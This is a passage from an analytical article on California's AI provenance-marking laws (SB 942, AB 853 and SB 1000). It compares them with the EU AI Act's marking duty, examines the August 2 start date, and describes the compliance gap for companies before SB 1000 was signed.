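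Becker went further in a television interview that Maxwell quotes, saying "This is now a global standard really because of my bill". This is an overstatement, because a California Senate committee was already quoting Europe's marking duty in April 2024, five months before Newsom signed SB 942. The bill did not create that duty, though it could have influenced the code, since drafting of the code began a year after the signing.

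The chairs' statement also complicates the idea that California revised its law to match Europe. If the code's drafters borrowed from SB 942, some of the similarities exist because Europe followed California. The legislature's analyses of SB 1000 contain little direct evidence either way. In the May analysis, Becker said the bill would reflect "international provenance disclosure regimes" but did not name any.

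Comparing the texts is more informative:

| Feature of the Act after SB 1000 | European rule | Effect of SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small providers must add marks | No user threshold, though the code offers small firms simpler ways to comply | Mostly closer to Europe |
| AI-altered content needs a mark, except after minor modification | Covers manipulated content, except after standard editing | Closer |
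| Marks must follow or work with industry standards | Marking methods must be interoperable | Closer |
| Providers need not offer a visible label | The code makes this optional for providers | Closer |
| No allowance for cost | Cost counts | Further away |
| No mark where it isn't technically feasible | Feasibility limits how good the mark must be, not whether to add one | Further away |
| Text needs no mark | Text needs a mark | No change |

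European rules therefore help explain two changes that seem to conflict. Ending the user threshold made the Act stricter and ending the visible-label option made it looser, but both brought it closer to the European rules for providers. The similarity doesn't prove that Becker copied those rules, because he also gave separate reasons for each change. The European marking duty can't explain California's rules for cameras, since it applies to providers of AI systems.

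#### A start date that was only partly shared

August 2 is an unusual starting date for a California law. AB 853 does not explain it, but LexBlog, a site that publishes articles by law firms, reported in 2025 that the legislature chose it to align with the EU's AI Act. Piedmont Exedra gave the same reason after Becker's August 2026 news conference and added that the delay gave AI companies more time. Both reasons are plausible, but extra time alone doesn't explain why the legislature picked that day.

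Becker told the television station KPIX that lawmakers had worked closely with the European Union while developing the legislation so that both laws could start together. That may be true of AB 853, but it doesn't fit SB 942 as enacted. When California chose January 1, 2026 as SB 942's start date, the European Union had already set August 2, 2026 for its marking duty. The August date entered the California legislation only with AB 853's September 2025 amendments.

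The European Union then postponed its own duty for many systems. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026, the European Parliament approved it on June 16, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on June 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Systems that were on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from August 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the December date replaced an earlier proposal for February 2027.

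A company that had launched an image generator in 2024 and had two million users would have had to mark its pictures from August 2 in California, but not until four months later in Europe. Most well-known generators were in this position, so the two laws began together mainly for new products. Becker's announcement did not mention Europe's exception for existing products, and neither did the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on* (2026), published the day after the rules began.

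The legislature could have copied the four-month transition. The European Parliament voted for it on the same day the Assembly's privacy committee considered SB 1000, and the bill could still be amended until late August. Instead, the legislature made SB 1000 effective immediately. Europe's influence therefore explains the date chosen in 2025 much better than the 2026 timetable.

### Repairs to the first two bills

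The California Legislature's April 2026 analysis discusses SB 1000 under the heading "Cleaning up CAIT", where CAIT refers to the Act. Much of the bill is cleanup. It settles whether AI edits need a hidden mark, gives the checking tool a more accurate name, and brings providers' marks closer to the formats that platforms must read.

The legislature helped create the mismatch over formats that it had to address in 2026. The mismatch arose when the 2025 amendments made a concession to platforms by limiting their duties to recognised formats.

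But two of SB 1000's biggest changes, removing the user threshold and removing the visible label, were policy choices rather than repairs. The threshold was hard to apply, but the legislature could have clarified how to count users instead of covering everyone. It could also have kept the label and reworded it to distinguish AI-generated content from AI-altered content.

SB 1000 also left some obvious faults uncorrected. The bill reprints all the Act's definitions, including the one for GenAI hosting platforms, which is still garbled because some words are missing. It amends the section on penalties without adding hosts to the rule that counts each day as a violation. It refers twice to the "AI disclosure verification tool", apparently because someone replaced only part of the old name. New gaps, such as a ban on false claims that loses its penalty in 2029, make another corrective bill fairly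 likely.

Of the five explanations, the plan best accounts for the new duties in AB 853, company objections best account for the cuts to those duties, and the European rules best account for the August 2 date. SB 1000 was mostly a repair bill that Becker negotiated with companies and advocacy groups. The exception was its removal of the threshold, which is best explained by the aim stated in the legislature's analyses of covering people who modify open-source systems. The European rules, which also had no threshold, may have made that choice easier.

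### Why SB 1000 missed August 2

The published record contains no stated reason for the missed deadline, but the calendar was part of it. SB 1000 became ready for a final Assembly vote on July 2, and the legislature normally spends most of July in recess. To meet the deadline, the Assembly would have had to pass the bill almost at once, then the Senate to accept the June amendments and Newsom to sign it.

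The bill also had unresolved problems. In June, the Assembly committee's staff had suggested delaying the disclosure about assistive technology, and in early July open source developers were still fighting the rule on terminating licences. The August 21 amendments dealt with both. This suggests that Becker needed the extra weeks to negotiate, although he may simply have used the delay the recess had already caused.

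The legislature accounted for less than half of the gap. It finished with the bill on August 27, 25 days after the Act became operative. Newsom signed it 34 days later, along with other AI bills. He did not explain the timing in his announcement.

An Assembly analysis of the August 21 version of SB 1000 still described the bill as updating the Act before it took effect on August 2, though that date had already passed.

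### What the gap meant for companies

During the 59 days between the two dates, large providers had to follow rules that the legislature was about to replace. At his August 3 news conference, Becker said he expected companies to comply. He also discussed SB 1000, which would remove some of the requirements.

For example, companies needed the visible label option for less than two months after the Act began on August 2. A company that didn't offer it risked a penalty of $295,000 (59 days at $5,000 each) if each day counted as one violation. SB 1000 then ended any suit already filed over the missing option, but companies probably could not count on this protection when the Act began, because the Assembly committee's detailed summary of the June draft doesn't mention it.

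Providers with licensees faced a similar problem. If they had renegotiated their contracts to meet SB 942, they could keep the new terms, but SB 1000 no longer required those terms.

The gap probably disrupted hidden marks less, because both versions required them and Europe was about to require them too. But a company that had prepared its older systems for Europe's December date had to be ready four months earlier in California.

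Some duties also grew when the gap ended. A provider that had read SB 942 as covering only wholly AI-generated pictures had to start marking AI-altered ones on September 30. The final text was available in late August, but a provider that waited for Newsom's signature before changing its software was already late.
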